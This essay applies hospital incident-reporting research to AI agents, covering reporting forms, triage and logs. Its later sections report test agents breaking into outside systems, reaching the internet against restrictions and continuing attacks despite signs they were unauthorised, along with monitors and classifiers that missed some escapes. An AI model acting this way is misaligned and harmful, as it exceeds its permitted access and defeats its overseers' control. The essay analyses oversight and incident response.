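*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services, found that hospital staff had reported 14% of the events for which it had data in which medical care had harmed a patient. The sample was 780 randomly chosen patients who had left hospital in October 2008, all on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Reviewers screened their records, and doctors examined the suspicious ones and found 302 such events. The office then asked the hospitals whether each event was in their incident reporting systems. Hospitals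 answered for 293 events, and staff had reported 40 of them.

Staff were no better at reporting the worst events. They had reported two of the 18 that left a patient dead or permanently disabled. Four patients bled to death after receiving blood-thinning drugs, and none of those deaths was in a reporting system.

Staff discovered 16 of the 40 reported events through checks designed to find problems, such as skin assessments for patients at risk of pressure ulcers. They noticed the other 24, about 8% of all the events, during ordinary care, as a clerk would notice an agent's mistake. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the office requested the reports roughly two years after the events, and some hospitals may have lost reports or been unwilling to release them.

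*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) studied three large American hospitals that had invested heavily in patient safety. Trained reviewers searched 795 patients' records for "triggers", such as an antidote or an order to stop a drug, and investigated each one, which uncovered 354 harmful events. An automatic search of discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found four.

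The three figures add up to the study's total of 393. So unless Classen and colleagues credited each event to only one method, the reviewers missed all four events that staff had reported. Staff reports were very rare, but they may have contained information that the records didn't.

Most drug side effects also go unreported. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) combines 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the side effects researchers found by intensive searching with those reported to official schemes. In the median study, 94% were not reported. Family doctors failed to report 80% of serious side effects, compared with 95% of all side effects, but in hospital studies 95% of even the serious ones went unreported.

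| Source | How researchers counted the events | Share that staff reported |
|---|---|---|
| HHS Office of Inspector General | Doctors reviewed Medicare patients' records | 14% |
| Classen and colleagues | Reviewers and software searched 795 patients' records | 1% |
| Hazell and Shakir | 37 studies used various intensive searches | 6% (median) |

These percentages combine failing to notice an event with failing to report it, so they don't answer the question directly. A nurse who mistakes a drug reaction for part of the illness can't report it. The 2012 study allows a rough separation of the two. For each unreported event, the office asked hospital administrators whether staff would have recognised it as something to report. For 62% of all events, the administrators thought staff would not have. Another 25% were of kinds that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time.

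Staff therefore probably recognised about 39% of the events as reportable (the 14% they reported plus the 25% they didn't), which means they reported about 36% of the events they recognised. This is only an estimate, because the administrators were partly guessing, but it is much higher than the 5% in the earlier invented example of an agent with a million sessions a day. The figures also suggest that hospitals lose more reports because staff don't recognise an event than because they recognise it and keep quiet.

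### Did reporting improve?

The office repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals responded about 266 harmful events. They had captured 35% and missed 49%, and the office couldn't tell whether they had captured the rest.

The two studies measured different things, so the big apparent improvement on 14% needs careful interpretation. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the official summary from the HHS Office of Inspector General, counts events in "other surveillance systems" as well as in incident reports. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time patient monitoring systems flagged 40%. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from hospitals searching for harm, rather than from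 nurses and doctors becoming more willing to report it.

Legal duties didn't ensure reporting either. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) examined 94 events hospitals had captured. Federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of these to an outside body, and they reported five. Confusion about the rules probably explains some of the failures. One hospital didn't report an infection because it believed the patient had arrived with it, but reviewers found that the infection had developed more than three days after admission.

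People sometimes fail to report even events that are hard to miss. Nursing homes did not report 43% of the falls that put Medicare residents in hospital with a major injury, according to a September 2025 finding listed on the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Events* page.

### Asking patients instead of waiting for them

Patients resemble an agent's end users more closely than nurses do, because they experience the result, know things that nobody wrote down, and know little about how the result was produced.

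In Massachusetts, doctors compared the records of 998 former hospital patients with what those patients said in interviews. The interviews revealed at least one harmful event for 23% of the patients, and the records for 11%. The two sources often differed on which patients had suffered one, with agreement of 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

The records contained 11 serious events that better care could have prevented. The interviews revealed 21 more, so the records held only about a third of the 32 known events. Nine of those 21 became apparent after the patient had gone home. The interviews took place six to twelve months after discharge and left out anyone too ill to take part, so they probably missed some events too.

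Patients are right fairly often about what happened to them. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, describes a survey of more than 2,000 recent patients in the same state. Doctors reviewed the events these patients described and agreed that more than 70% were genuine cases of harm. In *Adverse events during hospitalization*, also based on a patient survey, doctors judged 18% of the events serious or life-threatening and 31% probably preventable.

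The patients in these studies were answering questions. They didn't have to decide that an event was worth reporting, find out where to report it, or fill in a form. The studies are therefore good evidence for asking end users about agents, but not for relying on them to report problems with a button.

A company could ask a random sample of users, a few days after a session, whether they had needed to undo, correct or redo anything the agent did. The delay would give users time to discover problems such as missing appointments. Random sampling would also let the company estimate how often users notice problems, which voluntary reports can't. If 20 out of 1,000 users described a genuine problem, the company could estimate that between about 1% and 3% of sessions had a problem that users noticed. It would learn very little about rare faults, since a fault that occurs once in 10,000 sessions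 would appear on average once in 10,000 replies.

### When a high count is good news

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) found that detected drug error rates were higher in hospital units where staff thought more of their manager. She had expected better-led teams to make fewer errors. The study covered eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, investigators read patients' charts, visited the units and collected confidential reports. Staff also answered a survey about their manager and colleagues. The detected error rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days, and its correlation with the manager's rating for coaching was 0.74.

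Edmondson's explanation is that staff in well-led units were more willing to report errors. Her best evidence is that coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 with those that also appeared in the charts. If good managers' teams had just made more errors, the two correlations should have been much the same. A second researcher, who hadn't seen the error rates or survey answers, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates.

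The atmosphere could differ greatly between units. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse from a punitive unit who had made a mistake: "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

With only eight units, a difference as large as the one between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily arise by chance. Edmondson also accepts that she can't separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected.

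Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, analysed nearly 5.9 million reports from English hospitals. They found no significant association between a hospital's reporting rate and its death rate or its patients' satisfaction. The reporting rate also had almost no correlation (0.09) with the share of staff who said in a national survey that they had seen an incident in the past month. If reports tracked incidents closely, hospitals where more staff saw incidents should have had higher reporting rates. They advise against using reporting rates to judge how safe a hospital is.

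The same problem would affect anyone comparing AI products. Suppose two agents handle the same number of sessions in a month, and one misbehaves 100 times and the other 300 times. The first agent's company has an obvious reporting button and answers everyone who uses it, so people report 10% of the events. The second agent's company puts its form three menus deep, and people report 2%. The better agent gets ten reports and the worse one gets six. A customer who chose the agent with fewer reports would get the worse one, and a regulator who published the counts would give the first company a reason to hide its button.

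A high number of reports can also be a bad sign. In *Patient Safety Culture and Its Work-Related Predictors Among Hemodialysis Nurses in Jeddah*, a 2026 survey, nurses who had reported more than 21 events tended to rate safety culture worse than those who had reported none. They may have reported more because they worked where more went wrong. In the American study of 2012, ten of 34 administrators said that data from their systems could be hard to interpret, since a rise in reports might mean more events or better reporting. A company would need a second measure, such as a review of randomly chosen logs, to tell which was true.

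### Why people keep quiet

Most of the unreported events in the 2012 study were ones staff probably didn't consider reportable. Administrators explained that nobody had made a visible error, or that the harm was a known side effect, was slight, had been put right or happened all the time. Staff had reported every fall in the sample but only one of 17 events involving catheters. Hospitals often train staff to report falls, and none of the 34 whose administrators were interviewed had a list of everything staff should report.

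The 2025 study found much the same. Staff didn't consider 46% of the missed events to be harm and couldn't distinguish another 20% from the patient's illness, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*.

People who use agents could easily reason the same way. An employee who expects AI to make things up may treat an invented receipt as a known side effect. A clerk who has restored the missing appointments may think the harm is already fixed. Faults seem more normal the more often they happen, so people may stop reporting the ones that affect them most. A short list of examples, such as "it said it had done something it hadn't", would probably help more than a general request to report misbehaviour.

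Lack of time is harder to fix. Observers who followed 26 nurses in hospitals known for good nursing saw almost one problem an hour per nurse, such as a missing drug or missing information. In 93% of cases the nurse worked around the problem and told nobody who could have stopped it from happening again. That was often sensible from the nurse's point of view. If each report took three minutes, reporting every problem would take 24 minutes of an eight-hour shift, and the patient would still need the missing drug. Someone who spends the day correcting an agent's work is in much the same position.

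Administrators also suspected that staff sometimes assumed a colleague would report the event. This assumption is especially likely with a widely used agent, since each user can suppose that the developer already knows.

Fear matters too, but the evidence doesn't show that it's the main reason people don't report. Howell and colleagues found fewer reports in hospitals where staff said management punished people involved in incidents, but the correlation was only −0.18. *Safety culture and adverse event reporting in Ghanaian healthcare facilities* found a correlation of 0.06 between how often staff reported events and how well their workplace responded to errors.

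*Patient safety culture in a university hospital emergency department in Switzerland* describes a department that did comparatively well on responding to errors without punishment, yet 65 of the 98 people who answered the survey had reported nothing in six months. The American hospitals in the comparison did worst on this measure but had the most frequent reporting. The researchers couldn't test these differences statistically, but the results suggest that removing blame isn't enough to make people report.

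These studies may also understate the role of fear. Howell and colleagues compared whole hospitals, so a unit where staff were afraid and one where they spoke openly would have cancelled each other out if they were in the same hospital. The reasons in the Inspector General's study came from administrators, who may not know that their nurses are afraid of them and have little incentive to say so if they do.

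Finally, people may stop reporting if nothing seems to come of it. Only five of the 40 reports in the 2012 study led to a change in policy or practice. English hospitals had higher reporting rates where staff said they heard about incidents (a correlation of 0.23) and about changes made as a result of reports (0.20), though this could be because hospitals with more reports have more to tell their staff.

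### What has increased reporting

*Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi et al., 2024) reviewed 15 studies of attempts to get health workers to report more side effects and medication errors. The best-supported method was to give workers a training session, a reminder card and a report form. In five studies with 21,655 participants, this tripled the number of reports, although the true effect could plausibly range from 1.5-fold to almost sixfold.

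The extra reports included important ones. Reports of serious reactions rose 3.3-fold, and those of unexpected reactions 4.7-fold. In two of the studies, reports about new drugs rose 8.7-fold. This is encouraging for reporting on agents, because a developer most needs to hear about unexpected behaviour in a newly released product.

In another study, reports doubled after a hospital added questions about side effects to the form that staff already filled in when a patient left. Shalviri and colleagues found the evidence too weak to tell whether a link to the reporting form in patients' electronic records had any effect. The questions could plausibly work better because they prompt everyone who fills in the form to think about whether something happened, while a link saves time for someone who has already decided to report. An employer could add a similar question, such as "Did you have to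 correct the agent?", to the screen on which staff approve an expense claim.

Even these improvements would leave most events unreported. If staff report 6% of side effects, tripling reports would raise the share to 18%, and doubling them would raise it to 12%. Shalviri and colleagues rate the evidence for both methods as low-certainty, and all the studies took place in large hospitals in rich countries.

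The evidence for financial incentives is no stronger. Some of the studies combined them with other rewards, fines, training and reminders, and Shalviri and colleagues could not tell whether these combinations increased reporting. Staff might also provoke faults to earn the payments.

Some hospitals instead thank people publicly for a "good catch", meaning an error they stopped before it did harm. In principle, this counters people's habit of treating a near miss as a success, because it shows them the catch was worth mentioning. But the evidence is on packages of incentives, so it doesn't show the effect of recognition alone. Public thanks could also discourage someone from reporting a good catch that began with their own careless approval, so an employer should ask people before naming them.

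None of the 15 studies counted false reports. This is a serious gap, because a method that triples genuine reports might increase false ones tenfold. False reports can create a lot of work, as they did for the maintainers of the software tool curl.

### Reporting an agent at work

Comparable figures for agents would have to show how many failures people notice and how many of those they report. A count of thumbs-down presses isn't enough. Suppose users press the button in one session out of 200 and notice misbehaviour in one out of 100. They might be reporting half of what they notice, or they might be pressing it because the agent was slow or its answer too long, and reporting almost no misbehaviour. The button also appears as soon as the agent finishes, but the clerk learns about the missing appointments when a patient phones, perhaps weeks later.

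There is a little more evidence from coding agents. In the sessions Tang and colleagues analysed, developers often objected to an agent's work, but they were complaining to the agent, which doesn't show that they told their employer or the company that made it. At OpenAI, the internal monitor flagged some cases that employees had not reported. Some of those employees may have noticed the problem and others may not have, so this doesn't give a reporting rate either.

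Unlike a nurse's complaint to a colleague in the corridor, a complaint to an agent stays in the log. With users' permission, a company could have software search the logs for objections such as "I told you not to delete that" and treat each as a possible report. Users would have nothing extra to do, so lack of time would no longer stop them from reporting. This would work less well for the booking agent, because the clerk has no reason to reopen an old conversation to complain.

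Clinicians who use AI tools may report even less than the hospital studies suggest. The events in the Inspector General's latest study date from 2018, before today's agents, so the study can't show how staff respond to an AI system's mistakes. A doctor who deletes an invented allergy from a draft summary may consider this editing and not report it. If the allergy stays in the record, the next doctor may have no way to tell that an AI put it there, just as staff in that study couldn't tell harm caused by treatment from the effects of illness.

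Hidden use is another reason to expect fewer reports, because reporting a problem with a banned tool means admitting to having used it. Reports would then come mainly from people using approved tools, and the hospital could wrongly conclude that only approved tools fail.

People may also be more willing to report an agent than to report medical harm, as long as they didn't approve the agent's action themselves. A nurse who reports an error may get a colleague into trouble, whereas someone who reports an agent is mostly complaining about a product. Hospital figures can't show whether this difference outweighs the reasons for staying silent.

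### Following a fault from event to report

Extending the planted-fault study for booking staff could settle much of this. After a fixed time, a supervisor would check whether anyone had reported the fault, then ask the clerk, as before, whether they had noticed it. Counting the faults that occurred, were noticed and were reported would separate how often staff notice faults from how often they report the ones they notice. Most of the hospital studies combine these two rates.

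The hospital could randomly assign teams to one of four ways of reporting. The first group would have only the usual form. The second would answer a question at the end of each shift about whether they had needed to correct the agent. The third would answer the same question and get a reply to every report within a week. The fourth would have the same as the third, plus a written promise that nobody would be disciplined for an honest mistake.

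The fourth group would test whether fear keeps people quiet. If it does, the promise should mainly increase reports of faults the clerk had approved, and make little difference to reports of faults she had no part in. If both kinds of report increased equally, she probably took the promise as a sign that the hospital wanted reports. If neither increased, fear was probably not the obstacle.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose staff report 36% of the faults they notice, the estimate from American hospitals, and the daily question raises this to 50%. The researchers would need about 190 noticed faults in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If staff notice 28% of faults, as programmers did in the first round of the coding experiment, the researchers would have to plant nearly 700 in each group, and more if colleagues influence one another. In a single hospital,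 that many planted faults would lead staff to expect them, but several hospitals with the same agent could share the work.

Staff who had agreed to the study would know that somebody wanted to hear about faults, so they might report more than usual. The researchers should also review a random sample of ordinary logs from before and during the study for real failures, and check how many of those failures staff reported. They should count mistaken reports too, since the hospital has to read every report.

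If staff who were asked every day reported most of the faults they noticed, hospitals would do best to keep asking and put the rest of their effort into helping staff notice more. If staff reported only one in ten of the faults they noticed, despite the daily question, the replies and the promise, it would be a mistake to rely on them for early warning, however observant they were.

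## What happens to a report once it is made

If the clerk reports the 60 missing appointments, her report has to be triaged along with all the others that arrived that week. The flood of poor reports at curl points to a shortage of people with the time to assess reports and act on them. Supporters of confidential reporting and legal duties mostly worry about a different problem, that too few people report.

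Collecting more reports can make that second shortage worse. In a standard queueing model, reports arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to assess. If *λ* reports arrive on an average day and the team can assess *μ*, the average time from arrival to decision is 1 / (*μ* − *λ*) days. A team that can assess ten a day takes an average of one day when nine arrive, and ten days when 9.9 arrive. If 11 arrive, the backlog grows by about one report a day and never clears.

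A campaign that raised the number of reports from nine to 11 a day would therefore do harm unless the team also grew or got better at sorting reports. If the team can recognise the one urgent report in ten at a glance and deal with it first, urgent reports will hardly wait, even while the others pile up. But the team can recognise an urgent report only if it contains enough information to show it is urgent.

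### Seven fields or 53

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents before designing their own form, FLARE-AI. Some of the systems belong to AI developers, and others to security organisations and public databases. Only three allow anonymous reports. The forms have between seven and 53 fields.

| Form | Systems it covers | Required fields | All fields |
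|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's form for security vulnerabilities | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic's form for security vulnerabilities | Anthropic's | 5 | 9 to 20 |
| AI Incident Database | Any | 7 | 19 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Any | 18 to 20 | 28 to 45 |
| ATLAS, run by the research organisation MITRE | Any | 15 | 53 |
| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17 to 30 |

The clerk doesn't know which company's model is inside the booking agent, so she can't tell whether to use OpenAI's form or Anthropic's, and both are for security vulnerabilities anyway. Even AI researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they hadn't known about some of the developers' reporting routes.

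Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including developers, universities and security groups. People who report flaws wanted a simple form, while those who receive reports wanted detail. To fix a fault, a developer needs to know which version of the model was involved and how the person was using it. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, their own software or other companies' products. Most forms, however, have a field only for the model's name.

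As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 people start to fill in a report form. If the form is short, 600 finish it, but only 20% of their reports contain enough to act on. If it is long, 150 finish it, and 70% of their reports contain enough. The short form produces slightly more usable reports (120 compared with 105), but it also produces 480 that the team has to discard or follow up, compared with 45 from the long form.

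Following up with the people who filed them can make many of those 480 reports usable, but this isn't possible for the anonymous ones. A form that allows anonymity therefore needs to be longer, or whoever runs it has to accept more unusable reports.

### How FLARE-AI shortens the form

FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions, about existing harm, bad intent and child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the third is yes, the form stops and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. The other two answers determine which questions come next, so somebody reporting an agent's ordinary mistake isn't asked about an attacker's methods. Only six fields are compulsory, but people can fill in up to 30.

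The branching is sensible, but it relies on people answering the opening questions correctly. The clerk might say that no harm occurred, because she restored everything, or that harm did occur, because a patient had a worrying phone call. She can't know whether an attacker could make the agent delete appointments. It would suit her better to answer "don't know" and get a short general form than to guess and get the wrong questions.

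Longpre and colleagues tested early versions of FLARE-AI with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had already found. These sessions exposed confusing terms and missing options, which the team fixed. But the participants were used to describing software faults, and the team did not consult a hospital or an ordinary office, so it's unclear how well a nurse or an accounts clerk could use the form. The team has not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or quicker triage.

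### One report for everyone affected

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) says that telling a dozen organisations about a flaw they share could take a day or more of filling in forms. Its reporting tool, FLARE-AI, is supposed to do this with a single submission. It produces a report that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the person's answers, including the developer of any model they name. People can also download the report and send it themselves, without giving their name or leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server.

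Most of this routing wasn't working when FLARE-AI opened to the public as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. Zhu and colleagues explained that it could deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, it produced a list of suitable recipients and a file to download. This saved the reporter some work, but they still had to send the file themselves, which the routing was meant to do for them.

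Full routing would duplicate work. If ten organisations each spend five hours checking the same report, they will spend 50 hours on what may be a mistake. Sharing the result of the first check would save most of that time. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so they would probably need a neutral body to assess each report once and then warn them, much as NASA's analysts do for airlines.

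### What an agent report needs

A useful report about a chatbot can consist of little more than the question, the answer and the name of the model, but an agent's mistake may have started many steps before anyone could see it. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that normally looks up people's orders before advising them. The order system limits how many requests it will accept, so the agent sometimes can't see the orders and gives generic advice instead. A customer, who can't see the refused requests in the agent's log, would think the agent had become lazy.

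The information that distinguishes these explanations is usually spread across several organisations.

| What the team needs | What it helps to establish | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| The activity log, including instructions, tool calls, results and written reasoning | The step at which the task went wrong | The developer or deployer |
| The exact versions of the model and the software around it, with recent changes | Whether an update caused the fault, and who else is exposed | The developer, or the firm that built the agent |
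| The agent's tools and permissions | What it could have done, as well as what it did | The deployer, and users who connected their own accounts |
| The intended task and the real outcome | Whether anything went wrong at all | End users and frontline staff |

The urgency of a report depends partly on the agent's permissions. The booking agent's mistake can wait until Monday if the agent could edit only one clinic's calendar, but someone should restrict the agent that afternoon if it could edit every calendar in the hospital.

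Pustozerova and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts, would also keep records of what an agent stored in its memory and which tasks it passed to other agents. They are mainly concerned with attacks, where an instruction planted in an agent's memory may take effect weeks later, but the records would also help with innocent mistakes. For example, the booking agent might have noted in March that patients with the same surname were duplicates, and acted on the note in May.

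The log of what an agent did may no longer exist by the time someone reports a problem. In 2025 Ezell and colleagues noted that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Under agreements with some business customers, it stored nothing. If a patient phones a hospital seven weeks after its agent deleted an appointment, a log kept for 30 days will already have been erased. European law will require hospitals to keep logs for longer if the agent counts as high-risk, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify any log fields for tool calls, memory or tasks passed to other agents.

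Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs for longer where incidents are more likely or could be more serious, such as when an agent handles financial decisions. It would also make sense to keep them longer where consequences are slow to appear, so a calendar agent that books three months ahead needs a log that lasts more than three months. Longer logs are a privacy risk because they keep more patients' details in storage. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that incident reports can leak data and that attackers may target the reporting system itself. Keeping the log at the hospital and releasing only the relevant part would reduce these risks.

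For agents, attaching logs automatically is a better way to resolve the conflict between short and long forms, because most of what the recipient wants is already stored on a computer and people needn't type it. When people send feedback to OpenAI, they can include a conversation's identifying number, which lets the company find the log. The clerk could press a button, write "it deleted real appointments and told me they were duplicates", and let the software attach the versions, permissions and session number. Her sentence would add the one fact missing from the log, that the appointments were real.

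The hospital would have to agree to this, and the software firm might need to pass the report on to the model's developer. Outsiders would still depend on these companies, because a session number is useless to anyone who can't open the log.

### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

A company may not act on a warning even when the information is good. Before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, people and software at OpenAI had detected signs of trouble several times. The models were running as agents in an internal training and testing environment, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have, and no customers were using them. The case therefore doesn't show how often deployed agents misbehave, but it is an unusually detailed record of how a company handled early warnings. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

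| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unapproved message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to | The significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to a test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
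| 4 and 5 July | Heavy activity by agents caused an outage in an internal service | OpenAI investigated, repaired the service and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to check whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security tool raised another alert | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and on 20 July linked its models to the break-in |

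The main break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, more than six weeks after the first warning and two weeks after the on-call staff let the test continue, so the problem was clearly not a lack of observations.

The warnings had no effect, for different reasons. In May, one team knew something that the leaders handling the July outage did not. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether the team reported what it had seen, or to whom. In June, an alert reached people who could have stopped the test, but they decided not to. In July, staff found evidence of a serious security breach but treated it mainly as a fault in one service. They fixed that fault and carried on, much as people who survive a near miss tend to treat it as a success.

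The on-call staff were supervising tests of hacking ability, in which suspicious activity is normal, so it is easy to judge them too harshly. OpenAI also doesn't say how many similar alerts they had correctly dismissed. It accepts that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Jackson and Ford (2026) are less forgiving in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* and count several missed chances.

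The June decision looks reasonable enough if the staff knew only about that day's alert, but it is much harder to defend if they also knew what the other team had seen in May. As an invented example, suppose that one strange episode in 100 reflects a serious problem, and that each of the two observations is five times as likely when there is a serious problem as when there isn't. Either observation alone raises the chance of a serious problem from 1% to about 5%. Together they raise it to about 20%, provided they are independent, so somebody needs to see both.

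OpenAI and Hugging Face also each had evidence that helped explain the other's. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI tools, but the company didn't know which model was responsible. By the time the two companies compared findings on 20 July, OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face had found an OpenAI address during its investigation. An exchange where companies could compare such clues might have helped them make the connection sooner.

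### Who examined the response

METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident independently but reached no finding on how OpenAI had handled the warnings. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain that their agreement with OpenAI limited them to examining what the agents did and why, and excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for improvement. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why its staff didn't act earlier.

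The investigation also shows that even well-placed outsiders depend heavily on the company that holds the records. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. OpenAI gave them a more complete set only on their third visit, after they had pointed out gaps. It could also remove non-public information from their report. They praise OpenAI for its openness, and few companies have let outsiders see anything comparable. A clerks' union or a patients' group investigating the booking agent would be unlikely to get as much access.

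METR has since called for independent investigations into why agents misbehave. According to The Decoder, it wants outsiders to be able to search training data with AI tools, for example to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training. To explain how the company acted as well, investigators would need other records, such as alert queues, messages between teams and the reasons staff gave for closing a case.

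### New rules for escalation

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor that reads models' reasoning finds something concerning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

In June the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the test, whereas under the new rule they would need a reason to let it continue. The new rule would also cause more interruptions. If one severe alert in 20 is genuine, pausing for each one is worthwhile when the harm prevented by responding to a genuine alert is more than 20 times the harm caused by a pause. That condition seems easy to meet when the harm is a break-in at another company and the pause delays an experiment. It would be harder to meet in a hospital, where pausing an agent could itself delay patients' care.

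OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But an alert had reached staff two weeks before the breach and the test continued, so the rule about pausing may well matter more than better monitoring.

OpenAI is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing incident plan. Staff will triage and escalate such behaviour whether software or a person detects it. The procedure will define which kinds of behaviour require escalation, which teams must take part and who may pause the work. This addresses the failure in May more directly than a new monitor does. But the 30-minute targets apply to monitors' alerts, and the plan gives no equivalent for employees' observations. The same targets should apply when an employee sees agents getting around a restriction.

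In September OpenAI went further and published a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six cases from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe a new internal process for reporting safety issues. These changes give OpenAI's employees a clearer way to report problems, but a hospital clerk would still depend on her employer and the software firm to forward her report.

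### Measuring whether triage works

The easiest measure is the time to a first reply. It matters because people who hear nothing may stop reporting. A company can cut it to a second with an automatic thank-you, so only a reply from someone who has read the report should count. The company should also publish its slowest times, because the median would still be under a day if a team answered 95 reports within a day and ignored five urgent ones for a month.

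The share of reports that lead to a change is harder to manipulate, but easy to misread. In the American hospital study of 2012, it was five out of 40. NASA's aviation system issues only about one alert for every 250 reports, but that doesn't mean its analysts do worse work. If 100 people report the same fault and the developer fixes it, there is only one change for 100 reports, even though the team responded correctly. Counting distinct faults instead of reports avoids this problem. The company should also record why it decides not to fix a genuine fault, since some aren't worth fixing.

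Neither measure reveals serious reports that the team closed by mistake. A second team could look for these by re-examining a random sample of closed reports without knowing the original decisions. If it found four mistakes among 200, the company could estimate that about 2% of its closed reports were closed wrongly, with a plausible range of roughly 0.5% to 5%. Among 10,000 closed reports, that would be 50 to 500 mistakes. The company might find this estimate alarming, but it would be more useful than knowing that the average reply is fast.

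The most revealing measure is the time from the first warning to the first effective action. Whenever a company confirms a fault, it can search old reports, alerts and staff messages for the earliest sign of it. At OpenAI, nearly eight weeks passed between the observation in May and the decision to stop the tests. Such searches are prone to hindsight bias. A reviewer could reduce it by mixing the old reports with unrelated ones and asking colleagues who don't know the outcome which reports deserved urgent attention.

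A company could use the same search to find out whether it lacks reports or people able to act on them. Suppose it looks back at 50 confirmed faults. If somebody had reported 35 of them before the company acted, it should spend its money on people who can assess reports and on giving them the authority to intervene. If nobody had reported 45 of them, a larger triage team would have few reports to assess, and the company would do better to ask its users what went wrong.

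## How a report becomes a fix

Whoever acts on a report still has to choose a fix. The quick ones limit what an agent can do without changing how it tends to behave.

Suppose a publisher uses an agent to free up space on a shared drive. An editor tells the agent to delete temporary files and keep everything in the Archive folder. Two hours later the drive is still too full, and the agent deletes 300 files from Archive. The editor notices and reports it. The developer and the publisher have five possible fixes, listed here roughly from fastest to slowest.

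| Repair | Rough time | What it can cure | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a permission | Minutes | The agent can no longer delete anything | It may still overwrite files, and staff must delete the temporary ones by hand |
| Change the instructions | Hours | Misunderstandings about which folders are off limits | Disregard of an instruction the agent already had |
| Add a check outside the model | Days | Deletions in the folders the check covers | Damage by a route nobody thought to check |
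| Roll back to an earlier version | Days, or less if the old version is ready to run | Faults that came with a recent update | Faults the old version also had |
| Retrain the model | Weeks or months | The tendency itself, wherever the agent works | Whatever the new training failed to reach |

Withdrawing a permission is often the best first step, because it works before anyone knows the cause. In 2026 Waymo had a problem with its driverless taxis, which could slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. According to the American road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it was still developing a software fix. These changes made the cars less likely to encounter a flood, though no better at recognising one. Another NHTSA notice records that Waymo also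 restricted freeway driving when its cars were at risk of entering closed construction zones.

Giving an agent new instructions is nearly as quick. After Claude models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advised testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If a description turns out to be false, the model has no rule to follow.

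Better wording helps with some models more than others. Anthropic restarted its models from points partway through the break-ins and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Opus 4.7 was significantly less likely to continue when it saw clues that its attack was unauthorised. Claude Mythos 5 carried on much as before when the signs that it was on the real internet became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. A clear statement of which systems were off limits might well have stopped Opus 4.7, but it would have been unwise to rely on wording alone with Mythos 5.

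A check outside the model doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Anthropic built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before the command runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. But any check covers only certain actions. Anthropic tested its product safeguards on the three break-ins it had disclosed in July. Its cyberattack filters would have blocked all three, but its classifier for autonomous actions would have blocked only two.

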